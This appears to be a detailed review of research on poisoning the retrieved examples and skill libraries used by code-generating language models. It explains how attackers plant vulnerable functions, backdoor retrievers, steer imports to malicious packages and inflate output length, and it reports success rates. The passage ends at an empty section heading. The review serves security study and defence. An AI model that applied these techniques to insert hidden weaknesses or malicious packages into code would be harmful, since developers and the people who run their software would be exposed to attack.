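# Poisoned Retrieved Examples in Code-Generating Language Models: How Malicious Code Gets Copied and Which Defences Have Been Tested

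## How do code models use retrieved examples, and what does it mean to poison them?

Code-generating language models write software in response to a request in plain language or an unfinished piece of code. With many of them, the surrounding system first looks up existing code, such as a function from the same project or a snippet from a public collection, and adds it to the model's prompt alongside the request. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented code generation. It helps because a model's training stops at some date and usually includes no company's private code, and because a relevant function shows which libraries and conventions the new code should follow. But the output then depends on the collection of stored code as well as on the model, and people other than the user can often add to or change that collection. An attacker poisons it by planting or altering a piece of code so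 that the model writes harmful code when it imitates the example.

### From request to generated code

When a developer asks for a C function that writes a user's message to a log, the system passes the request to a retriever, which ranks the items in a knowledge base (a store of code, documentation or patches) by how well they match. *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 152 papers, lists the usual methods. The simplest look for exact function names. Keyword methods such as BM25 score items by the words they share with the request. Dense retrievers use a neural network *f* to turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The score of an item *c* for a request *q* is sim(*f*(*q*), *f*(*c*)), where sim is often the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Some systems follow links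 in the code, such as function calls, and hybrids combine several of these methods.

Many systems pass the retriever's shortlist to a re-ranker, a model that reads the request and each candidate together and picks the few that go forward. *CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) tests a pipeline of this kind, in which an embedding retriever searches a knowledge base of 12,053 functions, a re-ranker orders the results, and the system pastes the three best matches into the prompt. The paper writes the last step as *y* = LLM(*q*, *E*), where *y* is the generated code, *q* is the request and *E* is the set of selected examples. An attacker who cannot alter the model or the request can still try to get a malicious example into *E*.

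A code model can pick up patterns from the text in its prompt and use them for that prompt only, an ability known as in-context learning. Its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, do not change. A piece of code included in the prompt for this purpose is called an in-context example. A prompt can contain one or several, and Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested both one and three in *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*.

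Coding agents, which search a project and edit it over many steps, often replace this fixed pipeline with a search loop. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source agents and found that most search with tools like grep, which finds lines matching a text pattern, while only one used embeddings. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) reports that commercial assistants also search by keyword first. However, when Aktas (2026) compared methods in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, embedding search answered 65.2% of questions about a codebase correctly, against 46.2% for grep searches delegated to a helper agent. The code editor Cursor combines the two methods. According to its documentation page *Semantic & agentic search*, it splits a codebase into functions, classes and other logical blocks, stores an embedding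 of each, and uses that index alongside grep. The page also advises users to have the agent show existing patterns before it adds new ones, in effect recommending in-context examples.

Depending on the search method, a planted item has to match either the meaning of a request or the words an agent happens to search for. Gadey and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both tested the fixed pipeline, so their figures for how often poisoned code reaches the prompt may not carry over to an agent that searches with grep. Their results on what the model does with the code once it is in the prompt should carry over better, because that step is separate from the search.

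Some agents also keep a skill library, a store of small reusable tools written as code. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe how agents use these libraries. For each task, the agent fetches the skills that match best. It then either runs one of them or writes a new skill, using the fetched ones as in-context examples, and adds it to the library.

### A logging function with one call changed

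Gadey and colleagues give the example of a logging function. The harmless version sets aside a buffer, a fixed block of memory with room for 256 characters, and copies the user's message into it with the C function `snprintf`. `snprintf` takes the buffer's size as an argument and stops writing when the space runs out. In the poisoned version, the attacker replaces `snprintf` with `sprintf`, which does the same job without a limit. The logging function's name, buffer and purpose stay the same, but a message longer than the buffer now spills into neighbouring memory, where it can crash the program or, in bad cases, let the sender take control of it.

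The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of types of software weakness, lists this fault as CWE-120. A CVE label instead identifies one disclosed flaw in one product. The harmful part of a poisoned example is called its payload, and here the payload is a single function call.

The developer's request mentions C, logging and a user's message. The poisoned function matches it about as well as the original did, because the attacker left nearly everything the retriever scores unchanged, so the function ends up in the prompt. The model follows the function's pattern and may copy the unbounded write too, a process that can be called template-driven reproduction. The developer receives code that compiles and correctly logs every message of ordinary length.

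A knowledge base can lead a model to generate insecure code even with no attacker involved. Lin and colleagues mention `gets`, an old C function that reads input with no length limit. If a retrieved snippet uses it, the generated code may use it too. In poisoning, an attacker causes this deliberately, choosing the weakness and the kind of request whose answer should contain it.

### When an attack counts as a success

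The logging attack fails if a better match outranks the poisoned function, or if the model receives the function but writes the bounded version anyway. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) named the corresponding requirements the retrieval condition and the generation condition. They studied question answering, and one of their examples is a planted text that makes a system answer "Tim Cook" when asked who runs OpenAI. The two conditions can conflict, since a text that only repeats the question ranks very well but gives the model no false answer to repeat. They therefore built each text from two parts, one for each condition. With five planted texts per question in a database of 2,681,468 clean ones, they got the answer they wanted for 97% of the target questions in one standard dataset. The tiny share of planted text offered little protection because a retriever selects by match,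 so a planted text competes only with other texts that resemble the question.

In code, the part of a poisoned example that gets it retrieved and the part that causes harm tend to be mixed together. The logging function is retrieved because of its name, parameters and description, and a single changed call inside it makes it harmful.

Gadey and colleagues turn the two conditions into a measure, the attack success rate (ASR):

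$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i=1}^{|Q|} \mathbb{I}\left[\,p_i \in E_i \;\wedge\; \text{CWE}(y_i, w_i) = 1\,\right]$$

*Q* is the set of target requests. For request *i*, *pᵢ* is the poisoned example written for it, *Eᵢ* the set of examples in the prompt, *yᵢ* the generated code and *wᵢ* the weakness the attacker chose. CWE(*yᵢ*, *wᵢ*) equals 1 if the code contains that weakness. The symbol 𝕀 stands for 1 when both statements in the brackets hold and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives the share of requests on which the attack worked at both stages. The same quantity is a product:

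$$\text{ASR} = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

In a made-up example, 100 developers ask for a logging function. The poisoned function reaches the prompt in 50 cases, and the model copies its unbounded write in 40 of them, so the attack success rate is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If a better retriever let the poisoned function through only 5 times, the rate would fall to 0.04 with the same model. A model that copied the unbounded write less often could lower the rate just as much with the same retriever.

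One experiment shows why the two factors should be considered separately. Gadey and colleagues ran 50 programming requests for which nobody had prepared a poisoned example. A poisoned function still appeared among the top three results for 8 of them (16%), and 6 of those 8 outputs (75%) were harmful, giving an overall rate of 12%. The overall rate was low mainly because poisoned functions were rarely retrieved. Eight cases are too few to estimate the 75% precisely, but they suggest that a model can copy most of the poisoned code it is given even when the overall rate is low.

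The attack success rate also counts outputs that would have contained the weakness without poisoning. When the same researchers replaced the poisoned functions with harmless counterparts, the model Code Llama 13B still wrote that weakness in 25 of 85 outputs. An attack success rate is therefore most informative when compared with a clean run on the same requests. Lin and colleagues use a broader measure, the vulnerability rate, which is the share of generated programs with a security weakness of any type or cause. The two rates are not comparable, even when the numbers match.

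### Poisoning the training data instead

Earlier work on poisoned code studied training-time attacks, which change the model's weights. The victim gathers code from public repositories to fine-tune a model (train it further for some purpose), and that code includes the attacker's files. Early attacks of this type left the insecure code visible to static analysis (software that scans code for known bad patterns without running it). *TROJANPUZZLE* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) showed that the poisoned files need never contain the full payload, meaning the insecure code the attacker wants the model to suggest. The attack left out the payload's most suspicious word and used many variants to train the model to fill the gap with a word from elsewhere in the file. With 0.2% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, a model of 350 million parameters gave at least one insecure suggestion among ten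 for 20.42% of the relevant prompts. Two simpler attacks that showed the whole payload reached about 41%.

A year later, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) presented CodeBreaker in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*. They had GPT-4 rewrite the payload until scanners missed it in both the training files and the code that the trained model suggested.

Poisoned weights reach everyone who uses the model, and the developer sees no suspicious file. But Zou and colleagues point out that an attacker would struggle to tamper with a model that a large technology company trains and releases. Poisoning the knowledge base requires no influence over training, and it can take effect quickly. A fine-tuning attack has to wait for the next training run, whereas Cursor updates its index of a codebase every five minutes. The poisoned example has an effect only when it enters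 a prompt, and in a plain retrieval system, deleting the entry removes the source of the problem. In a skill library, deleting it may not be enough, because an agent may already have stored its own copies.

### Imitation and instruction

The attack also differs from indirect prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions in retrieved text. In an example from *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026), a user asks who designed the Oriental Courts. One of the retrieved passages includes a fake turn of conversation demanding an advertisement for Nike shoes, and the model writes the advertisement. The developer with the poisoned logging function, by contrast, still gets a logging function. *MINE* draws the distinction that poisoning changes the answer to a query, whereas injection changes the task. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the field, similarly describes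 injection as polluted data that gains control over what the system does.

Phan and colleagues protect a system by keeping the passages most relevant to the request and dropping those that stray from it. A filter of this type should drop an order to advertise shoes, but it is unlikely to remove a poisoned logging function when the user asks for a logging function, because that passage is highly relevant to the request.

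Retrieval does not reliably distinguish poisoning from prompt injection, because the hostile text has to be retrieved in both attacks. Zou and colleagues argued in 2024 that prompt injection takes no account of the retriever, which was true of many experiments that placed the hostile text directly in the prompt. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) criticises this shortcut and studies injected text that must first appear in the search results. The two attacks differ in what happens after retrieval. Researchers also use the terms differently. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) lists knowledge-base poisoning as one of two delivery routes for indirect injection, because the planted documents it considers carry hidden instructions. In that usage, "poisoning" refers to where the text is placed and "injection" to what it does, so a single document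 can be both.

Instructions are harder to tell apart from examples in code, since source files are full of comments addressed to whoever reads them. Wu and colleagues wrapped their payloads in harmless-looking structure that could include a comment asking for the code to be copied exactly. Such a comment is an instruction, even though it sits where programmers normally leave notes. An agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote and stored a new malicious skill on 41.8% of tasks with the wrapping, compared with 11.1% with the payload alone. The wrapping had other elements too, so the difference does not measure the effect of the comment. The 11.1% is more relevant here because in those cases the agent copied harmful code that came with no instruction. Gadey and colleagues used a different kind of comment, which falsely claimed that the code already handled the danger. These comments neither instruct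 the model nor show it how to do anything.

### What attackers are after

A planted weakness, like the unbounded write, does nothing until the attacker finds the finished program in use and exploits it, perhaps months later. Other payloads take effect sooner. Generated code may import a package that the attacker controls, or it may send passwords and access keys to an outside server as soon as it runs. Wu and colleagues use credential theft as a sample payload and note that such code runs with all the agent's permissions.

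Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DRAINCODE*, tried to increase the victim's computing bill. They inserted short strings into stored code to make a model keep writing after it had finished the task, adding functions that never run. They report up to 85% more delay, 49% more energy use and outputs more than three times as long. Some increases in their own results exceed those figures. For DeepSeekCoder-7B on RepoEval, a set of tasks that ask for a missing function in a real project, average output rose from 314 tokens (word fragments) to 1,024. Delay rose by 182% and energy use by 155%. The share of tasks solved on the first attempt fell slightly, from 33.1% to 31.9%, so a developer who only ran the tests would notice little.

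DrainCode is at the edge of the subject because its inserted strings look like gibberish and offer nothing to imitate. Like the logging attack, it needs the retriever, but it works by interfering with when the model stops writing. To make the strings, the attacker needs the weights of some open model. Strings made on one model also worked on others, though less strongly. DeepSeekCoder-7B, for example, wrote roughly 600 tokens in response to strings prepared on three different models. All four models tested were small, with seven or eight billion parameters. The experiments cut off every output at 1,024 tokens, so the longest averages reflect the cap more than how long the outputs would otherwise have been.

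## How does a poisoned example reach the model?

The poisoned logging function has no effect until it is in a store that a coding tool searches. Attackers can put it there in several ways, and the method they use largely determines how much they know about the people searching the store.

### Ways into the store

Public code is the most open route, because many teams fill a knowledge base from GitHub, Stack Overflow or other people's published datasets, and anyone can contribute to these. Gadey and colleagues assume an attacker who only publishes a poisoned function in one of these sources. The knowledge base in their experiments held corrected functions from ReposVul, a dataset of real vulnerabilities and their fixes. A team might choose such a collection because it wants secure code, and would have little reason to suspect the entries. However, the attacker cannot control whether anyone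 imports the poisoned source.

Agents with a skill library can acquire tools written by strangers. Wu and colleagues describe an attacker who submits a skill to a lightly reviewed public marketplace, ships it inside a package that the victim installs, or offers it in a "starter pack" of ready-made skills. The attacker also writes the description that the agent's search will match, and this description is enough to target the skill at one type of task.

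Coding assistants also read the project the developer is working on. *XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) surveyed seven major assistants and found that all of them gathered surrounding code automatically. None let the developer view, limit or log what went into the prompt, and the prompts did not distinguish one contributor's code from another's. The attacker is a contributor with permission to commit changes to the shared code. In a demonstration on GitHub Copilot, the researchers renamed one variable without altering what the program did. Copilot then wrote a database search open to SQL injection, a weakness that lets a user's input run as a database command. This happened even when the variable was in a separate, imported file. The vendor fixed the problem after the researchers reported it.

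In *Demonstration Attack against In-Context Learning for Code Intelligence*, an early paper on poisoned examples, Ge, Sun and colleagues (2024) imagined users leaving the choice of in-context examples to a downloaded tool or an outside service. This route now looks dated, but choosing good examples seemed like specialist work in 2024. A malicious tool would supply helpful examples until it detected a variable or function name that the attacker had chosen in advance. It would then rename variables in the examples, trying different names until the model's answer changed.

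With five examples in the prompt, StarChat correctly classified C functions as defective or not 60.3% of the time. After Ge and colleagues' attack, it was right 14.6% of the time, far worse than guessing. The damage was this large partly because the attack worked on each question separately, querying the model about 114 times for every answer it changed. Ge and colleagues also prepared examples on Code Llama and reused them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where the quality scores of code summaries fell by only 3% to 24%. Their tasks were finding defects and duplicate code, summarising code, and translating it from Java to C#. They did not test writing code from a plain request, so their results are weak evidence about poisoned code generation.

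### Why an unsafe function can rank first

Once the code is in the store, its rank depends on its match with the request. With **a** as the request's list of numbers and **b** as the stored item's, the cosine score is:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths as vectors. If each list had only two numbers, a request at (3, 4) and a logging function at (4, 3) would score 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while a date-parsing function at (4, −3) would score 0 against the same request. Gadey and colleagues used lists of 1,024 numbers, but the calculation is the same. The one changed call barely alters the logging function's embedding.

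The embeddings come from training on pairs of descriptions and code. In *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained their retriever on 412,178 Python functions with descriptions. Training taught it to score each description higher with its own function than with the other functions in the same batch. This objective does not measure whether the function is secure, so a function that fails to check its input can still fit its description perfectly.

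Keyword ranking has the same blind spot. The usual BM25 formula is:

$$\text{BM25}(q,c)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\,\frac{n(t,c)\,(k_1+1)}{n(t,c)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|c|}{L}\right)}$$

Here *n*(*t*, *c*) is the number of times the word *t* from the request *q* occurs in the item *c*, |*c*| is the item's length and *L* is the average length in the store. IDF(*t*) is larger for rarer words, and *k*₁ and *b* are constants that the operator sets. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, which limits what an attacker can gain by stuffing an item with keywords. The logging function doesn't need extra keywords, since it already contains words like "log" and "message". The difference between `snprintf` and `sprintf` affects its score only if the request mentions one of them.

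A re-ranker also scores results by relevance. All 85 of the functions that Gadey and colleagues planted were still among the top three results after re-ranking, although each test request described the planted function's purpose, which made a match more likely. The researchers hoped that the false safety comments they added would also help the functions match requests that mention security.

The choice of retriever still matters. With one planted item per known request, Lin and colleagues found that 38% of the examples fetched by an embedding retriever were vulnerable, compared with 5% for BM25. However, they picked the planted items with another embedding model, so BM25 might do worse against an attacker who chose items by their keywords.

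### What the attacker has to know

Poisoning is easiest when the attacker knows the user's request. Lin and colleagues suggest that an attacker could learn it from public project requirements or code-review discussions, then plant the vulnerable function that best matches it. In Gadey and colleagues' attack, the attacker only has to expect that somebody will want a certain kind of function, such as one that downloads a log file, and does not need to predict the wording of the request.

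The malicious contributor described by Štorek and colleagues can read a project's issue tracker to see which features are coming. Companies tend to standardise on a few assistants, so the contributor can also set up the same one at home and test a change before committing it. Assistants usually run with little randomness, so a change that works in testing will probably work again.

Without such clues, an attacker has to plant many more poisoned items. Lin and colleagues had to plant a vulnerable counterpart for every item in the store to match the effect of seven well-aimed items on an embedding retriever's results. An attacker can reduce the number needed by studying a sample of typical requests, or avoid guessing the task by tampering with the retriever.

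### Steering the model to a malicious package

*ImportSnare* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) used a sample of requests in an attack that tries to get a particular package name into the generated code. A developer who asks for a chart in Python normally receives code that imports matplotlib, a popular plotting library. Under the attack, the code imports a package with a similar name, which the attacker has uploaded to a public package repository or will upload later. When the program stops with an error about a missing package, the developer installs that package and runs the attacker's code.

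The attacker copies documents that mention the real library, adds two things to each copy, and leaves the copies where a retrieval system is likely to collect them. The first addition is a short, meaningless string meant for the retriever. A search program adjusts this string until the document's embedding moves closer to those of the sample requests. The second addition is a code comment that recommends the attacker's package to the model. The researchers had several language models draft recommendations, translated them into a total of eight languages, and kept the version that made a small local model most likely to write the package name. They compare the comment to indirect prompt injection because the model follows a suggestion and has no harmful pattern to imitate.

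Ye and colleagues used 80% of a collection of real programming questions to choose and tune the documents, and tested on the rest so that the attacker would not know the test requests. They counted an attempt as successful only if the attacker's package appeared in an import statement. They tried 21 package names in Python, Rust and JavaScript on GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now several generations old.

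The paper's headline figure is a success rate above 50% for popular libraries such as matplotlib and seaborn, both used for plotting, but this covers only the best cases. For matplotlib, the rate was 68% on GPT-4o mini, 27% on DeepSeek-V3, 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 19% on DeepSeek-R1, 10% on GPT-4o and 3% on GPT-4 Turbo. The best result for seaborn was 53%, for a package with the word "malware" in its name. All the seaborn rates are multiples of one fifteenth, so they probably come from 15 test requests. Misspelled package names succeeded less often, which the researchers attribute to the models' ability to correct typing errors.

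Results varied just as much by language. Claude 3.5 Sonnet imported the attacker's package for 50% to 96% of the Rust requests, depending on the package. None of the six models imported an attacker's JavaScript package for more than 16% of requests. Ye and colleagues attribute the lower JavaScript rates to the language's more flexible ways of importing code. Retrieval may also explain part of the difference, because only about two of the ten documents in each JavaScript prompt were poisoned, compared with seven for matplotlib.

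Even the lower rates are notable because models tend strongly towards familiar packages. In a separate test without retrieved documents, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 100 times to complete the import of a machine-learning package, and it produced scikit-learn every time. With poisoned documents in the prompt, it replaced scikit-learn with the attacker's misspelled version for 16% of the test requests.

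Tuning the documents made the attack much more successful. On GPT-4o mini, a plain recommendation with no string for the retriever put about three poisoned matplotlib documents in the prompt and succeeded 19% of the time, while the full attack put in seven and succeeded 68% of the time. However, the main experiments tuned the string on the same retriever that the victim used. When the victim switched to one of three others, the success rate for the pandas data library fell from 36% to 30%, 15% or 1%. For scikit-learn, it fell from 45% to 13% with one retriever and to zero with the other two. An attacker who cannot find out which retriever a system uses should therefore expect much weaker results, and a string tuned for embeddings would be little use against an agent that searches with grep.

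Ye and colleagues also report success with as little as 0.01% of the database poisoned. In that test, which used matplotlib and DeepSeek-V3, the success rate began to climb once the attacker had poisoned more than 3% of the documents mentioning matplotlib, which is equivalent to 0.01% of the whole database. The 3% is a better guide to the effort involved, since poisoned documents mainly compete for retrieval with others that mention the same library. In the main experiment, 0.15% of the database was poisoned, which by the same rough arithmetic is nearly half of its documents on the library. An attacker could hardly match that share across the public web for a library as popular as matplotlib, but a few documents might be enough for an obscure library with a handful of pages.

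### A backdoor in the retriever

Li and colleagues study an attacker who supplies the retriever but does not alter the model that writes the code. Developers who build their own retrieval system often download a ready-made model from a public hub such as Hugging Face. The attacker takes an open model, trains a backdoor into it (a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen signal) and publishes it as an improved version. The attacker must also get some vulnerable functions into the knowledge base, which the researchers assume is possible through public sources.

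The signal is an ordinary word in the developer's request. The researchers used "given", "file" and "get", each of which occurred in 6% to 8% of their test requests. They took training functions whose descriptions contained the chosen word and changed one name in the code, such as a variable name, to an unusual one. The retriever learned from these pairs to score code with the unusual name highly whenever the request contained the word. The attacker then puts the same name into the vulnerable functions. The attacker doesn't need to guess what developers will ask for, as long as some of them use the chosen word.

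Two earlier backdoors, BadCode and DeadCode, relied on similar associations but rarely got poisoned code into a prompt. In tests by Li and colleagues, the two backdoors placed a poisoned function among the top five results for at most 3.7% of targeted requests. Both came from research on code search, where a person can look further down the list, but a prompt has room for only the first few results.

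Li and colleagues trace BadCode's weakness to where it put the unusual name. To keep the code looking natural, BadCode put the name close to one with a similar meaning. The function's meaning still matched its description, so the retriever could learn to match the two without relying much on the new name. Li and colleagues instead replaced whichever name changed the function's embedding most, which made the unusual name a more useful clue during training. This raised the share of requests containing "file" that had a poisoned function in the top five results from 16% to 50%.

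The main experiments planted ten vulnerable functions in a knowledge base of about 22,000, less than 0.05% of the total. At least one was among the top five retrieved examples for 37% to 51% of the targeted requests, and among the top ten for 51% to 66%. The attacker did not need to see the knowledge base. The 51% top-five result came from a test where the researchers chose the functions using other public datasets. For "file", one planted function reached the top five 12% of the time, and planting 100 raised this to about 80%.

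The backdoored retrievers ranked results for ordinary requests slightly better than the clean one, so a developer testing them on such requests would have had no reason to reject them. Their mean reciprocal rank was about 0.66, compared with 0.61 for the clean retriever. This measure gives each request a score of 1 if the correct function comes first, ½ if it comes second, and so on, then averages the scores.

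The effect on the generated code is harder to measure. With the top ten results in the prompt, a judge model labelled 29% to 41% of GPT-4o's programs and 24% to 42% of DeepSeek-R1's as vulnerable. The paper reports rates of 18% for GPT-4o and 8% for DeepSeek-R1 without an attack, but comparing against these rates probably exaggerates the attack's effect. When BadCode targeted the word "given", 18% of DeepSeek-R1's programs were labelled vulnerable, but poisoned code reached the top ten for 0.4% of requests, which is too few to explain the rise from 8%. The retrained retriever may have returned different ordinary code, or the two figures may come from different requests.

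BadCode itself is arguably a fairer baseline, and the new attack raised the vulnerability rate by between 4 and 21 percentage points over it. The judge also made mistakes. When checked against human reviewers on 100 programs, it caught 71% of the vulnerable ones and wrongly flagged 23% of the safe ones. All the experiments used Python and one retriever, CodeBERT, which dates from 2020.

### Public and private code

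An attacker can easily publish poisoned public code but has to guess who will import it and what they will ask. The attacker can realistically expect requests for common tasks, such as plotting a chart or downloading a file, and can find plenty of sample questions on public forums. They are much less likely to know an exact request, except perhaps in open-source projects that plan their work in public. Poisoned code also has to outrank everything else on the subject, which favours attacks on less popular libraries. Ye and colleagues suggest that models rely more on retrieved documents for such subjects because their training covered them less.

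In a private codebase, the attacker's difficulty is mostly getting access. Outsiders normally cannot add code, so the attacker has to be an employee or someone using a stolen account. That person may know the planned features, the naming conventions and which coding assistant the company uses. Their poisoned function may also compete for retrieval with only a few functions similar to the one a colleague is about to request. It is therefore fairly realistic to assume that the attacker knows a lot, which would be a generous assumption for public code.

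But somebody who can commit code could also plant a weakness directly. Committing the logging function would already do that, because its unbounded write would become part of the company's software, where a reviewer or scanner might find it. The attack by Štorek and colleagues is harder to catch because the committed change is harmless in itself and the vulnerable code appears later, in a colleague's work.

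Outsiders can also get code into the prompt indirectly, even when a company keeps its own code secret. Ye and colleagues point out that companies often fill internal databases with pages collected from the web, and that developers rarely check every file in a repository they copy. Štorek and colleagues note that assistants may also draw on code from a project's dependencies, the outside packages it uses.

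The retriever backdoor works only if the victim uses the attacker's retrieval model and stores the attacker's code. A team that downloads a retriever and fills its knowledge base from GitHub could do both without noticing. If the knowledge base holds only the company's own code, the backdoored retriever has nothing harmful to fetch unless the attacker finds another way to add malicious code. Users of a commercial assistant do not normally choose its retrieval model, and an agent that searches with grep does not have one. The attack therefore mainly threatens teams that build their own retrieval systems.

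## How often does a weakness in a retrieved example reappear in the generated code?

When a poisoned function reaches the prompt, the model often reproduces the function's weakness in the new code. Lin et al. and Gadey et al. both planted weak functions in a knowledge base and counted how often this happened. Their figures imply that one such function in the prompt raises the share of weak programs by roughly 40 to 65 percentage points. However, the models they tested are small or old, and both groups used another language model to decide which programs were weak.

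### Planting real vulnerabilities

Lin and colleagues took 12,053 functions from ReposVul (6,956 in C, 2,810 in Java, 1,777 in Python and 510 in C++), each in a vulnerable and a corrected version. Each function had a matching request that described in plain language what it does. If the original code had no suitable comment, a language model wrote the description from the corrected version, and a manual check found 86% of these descriptions accurate. The clean knowledge base contained all the corrected functions, so for every request a planted function had to outrank a secure answer.

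In one set of tests, the attacker knew the request, and the researchers planted the one to nine vulnerable functions that best matched it. In the other set, the attacker did not know the request, and the researchers grouped the stored functions by code similarity and planted vulnerable counterparts of the most typical functions in each group. They ran both sets on four models with two retrievers, one based on embeddings and one on BM25. Most tests put a single example in the prompt.

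The table gives the vulnerability rate when the attacker knew the request.

| Model | Embeddings, none planted | Embeddings, one planted | Embeddings, nine planted | BM25, none planted | BM25, one planted | BM25, nine planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 42% | 47% | 27% | 30% | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18% | 34% | 37% | 22% | 28% | 33% |
| Code Llama 13B | 29% | 48% | 53% | 27% | 33% | 37% |
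| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 25% | 44% | 50% | 28% | 33% | 35% |

With the embedding retriever, the first planted function did most of the damage. Code Llama's rate rose by 19 points with one planted function and by only 5 more with nine. The 19 points also understate what happened when the model saw vulnerable code, because the corrected version often ranked higher and only 38% of the prompts contained a vulnerable example. If the other prompts were unaffected, the whole rise came from that 38%, and the vulnerability rate among them went up by about 50 points:

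$$\frac{0.48-0.29}{0.38}=0.50$$

The same calculation gives 50 points for DeepSeek-Coder and 42 points for GPT-4o and Llama 3.

Lin and colleagues conclude that models specialised in code are more susceptible than general ones, since Code Llama had the highest rates. But Code Llama also had the highest rate before any poisoning, and one planted function raised its rate only slightly more than Llama 3's (19 points compared with 16).

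BM25 looks much safer in the table, mainly because it was poor at retrieving relevant code. It ranked the right function first for 14% of requests, compared with 79% for the embedding retriever, so most of its prompts contained code for a different task. With nine planted functions, only 7% of the BM25 prompts contained a vulnerable example, yet Llama 3's vulnerability rate rose by 11 points. Those examples could explain at most 7 points of the rise, even if every program generated from them would otherwise have been secure. The rest must come from some other difference between the runs or from errors in judging the code.

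An attacker who did not know the request needed far more planted code. Adding vulnerable functions equal to 20% of the store (about 2,400) raised Code Llama's vulnerability rate from 29% to 36% with the embedding retriever. A single function chosen for a known request raised it to 48%.

Poisoning hardly changed how closely the generated code resembled the correct function. That suggests the code still did what the developer asked, although the researchers did not run it to check.

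### What affects the rate

Giving the model three examples instead of one made little difference. With five planted functions per request and the embedding retriever, the average vulnerability rate across the four models rose from 46% to 49%. With BM25 it rose from 33% to 34%. Llama 3 changed most, from 37% to 42%. In the three-example prompts, 44% of the examples were vulnerable, so the average prompt contained about 1.3 vulnerable examples. That is more vulnerable code than in the one-example prompts, but it usually appeared next to secure code, which may have offset much of the added risk.

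The vulnerability rate also rose with the similarity between the example and the request. Lin and colleagues measured similarity with a separate embedding model to avoid favouring the retriever under test. When the attacker knew the request, 28% of programs were vulnerable in the lowest fifth of the similarity scale and 53% in the highest. They suggest that a model follows an example more closely when the example fits the task well.

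However, the share of vulnerable examples also rose, from 8% in the lowest band to 42% in the highest. If a vulnerable example raises the rate by about 50 points, as the calculation above suggests, that increase would account for about 17 of the 25 points. Similarity itself may have had only a small effect. Comparing close and distant matches among vulnerable examples alone would have separated the effect of similarity from the effect of vulnerability.

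Some weaknesses appeared in the generated code more often than others. When the retrieved example was vulnerable to cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request to another site, the rate was 79%. It was 69% for path traversal, which lets a user reach files outside the intended folder, and 62% for SQL injection. Among the ten weaknesses the researchers highlight, the lowest rate was 36%, for code that accepts dangerous file uploads.

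These figures do not show which weaknesses models copy most readily, because the paper does not report how often each type appears without poisoned examples. A model might omit protection against request forgery whatever example it sees. Web frameworks also often provide that protection outside the function that handles a request, so a judge looking at one function could flag code that would be safe in a complete project.

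Programming language made little difference with the embedding retriever, where the average rates for the four languages were all between 45% and 47%. With BM25, the rate was 42% for C++ and 30% for C, but only 510 of the functions were in C++.

All these tests used examples in the same language as the request, or at least drew them from a store that contained a match in that language. In *Across Programming Language Silos*, Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025) also tested examples in a different language. They corrupted stored examples by reversing logical operators, deleting branches, introducing spelling errors and changing names. The corrupted code made small models much less likely to produce working programs when the example and the request used the same language, but did less damage when the languages differed. These were ordinary bugs, not security weaknesses, but the result suggests that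 a Java payload may carry over less reliably to a request for Python.

### Functions built for the attack

The attacker in Lin and colleagues' tests had to choose from existing vulnerabilities, and even the best match could fit the request poorly. Gadey and colleagues instead built each poisoned function for a task they expected someone to request. They started with a corrected function and chose a weakness that could plausibly occur in it. They then traced user input from where it enters the function to the operation where it could do harm, and removed the protection along that path.

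In one case, the original function lets users download log files and checks that the requested name stays inside the log folder. The poisoned version replaces the check with a step that only removes spaces around the name, so a user can request files from elsewhere on the server. The false safety comments mentioned earlier made little difference. Code Llama reproduced the weakness for 77 of the 85 functions without the comments and for 79 with them.

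The 85 functions covered ten weaknesses, with five or ten functions for each. The researchers wrote the 65 Java functions by hand and had a language model draft the 20 C functions, which they then checked. All 85 appeared in the prompts for the requests written to match them.

Code Llama 13B reproduced the chosen weakness in 79 of 85 programs, or 93%. Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B each did so in 68, or 80%. The researchers switched off any built-in reasoning mode so that the models would return code directly. The results therefore do not show whether a model would have noticed the weakness if it had reasoned first.

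All three models reproduced every planted case of four of the ten weaknesses, including command injection, where a user's input runs as a system command. Unsafe deserialization, which rebuilds program objects from untrusted data, appeared in only five of ten programs for each model. Gadey and colleagues think models tend to replace this pattern with a safer one. Results for other weaknesses varied by model. For example, DeepSeek-Coder reproduced four of the ten cases of poor input validation, while the other two reproduced all ten. With so few functions per weakness, only large differences like this one are informative.

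The attack still worked after the researchers rephrased all 85 requests. The average similarity between each request and its poisoned function fell from 0.77 to 0.72, but the retriever still found every function, and Code Llama reproduced 78 of the weaknesses.

### How much the poisoning added

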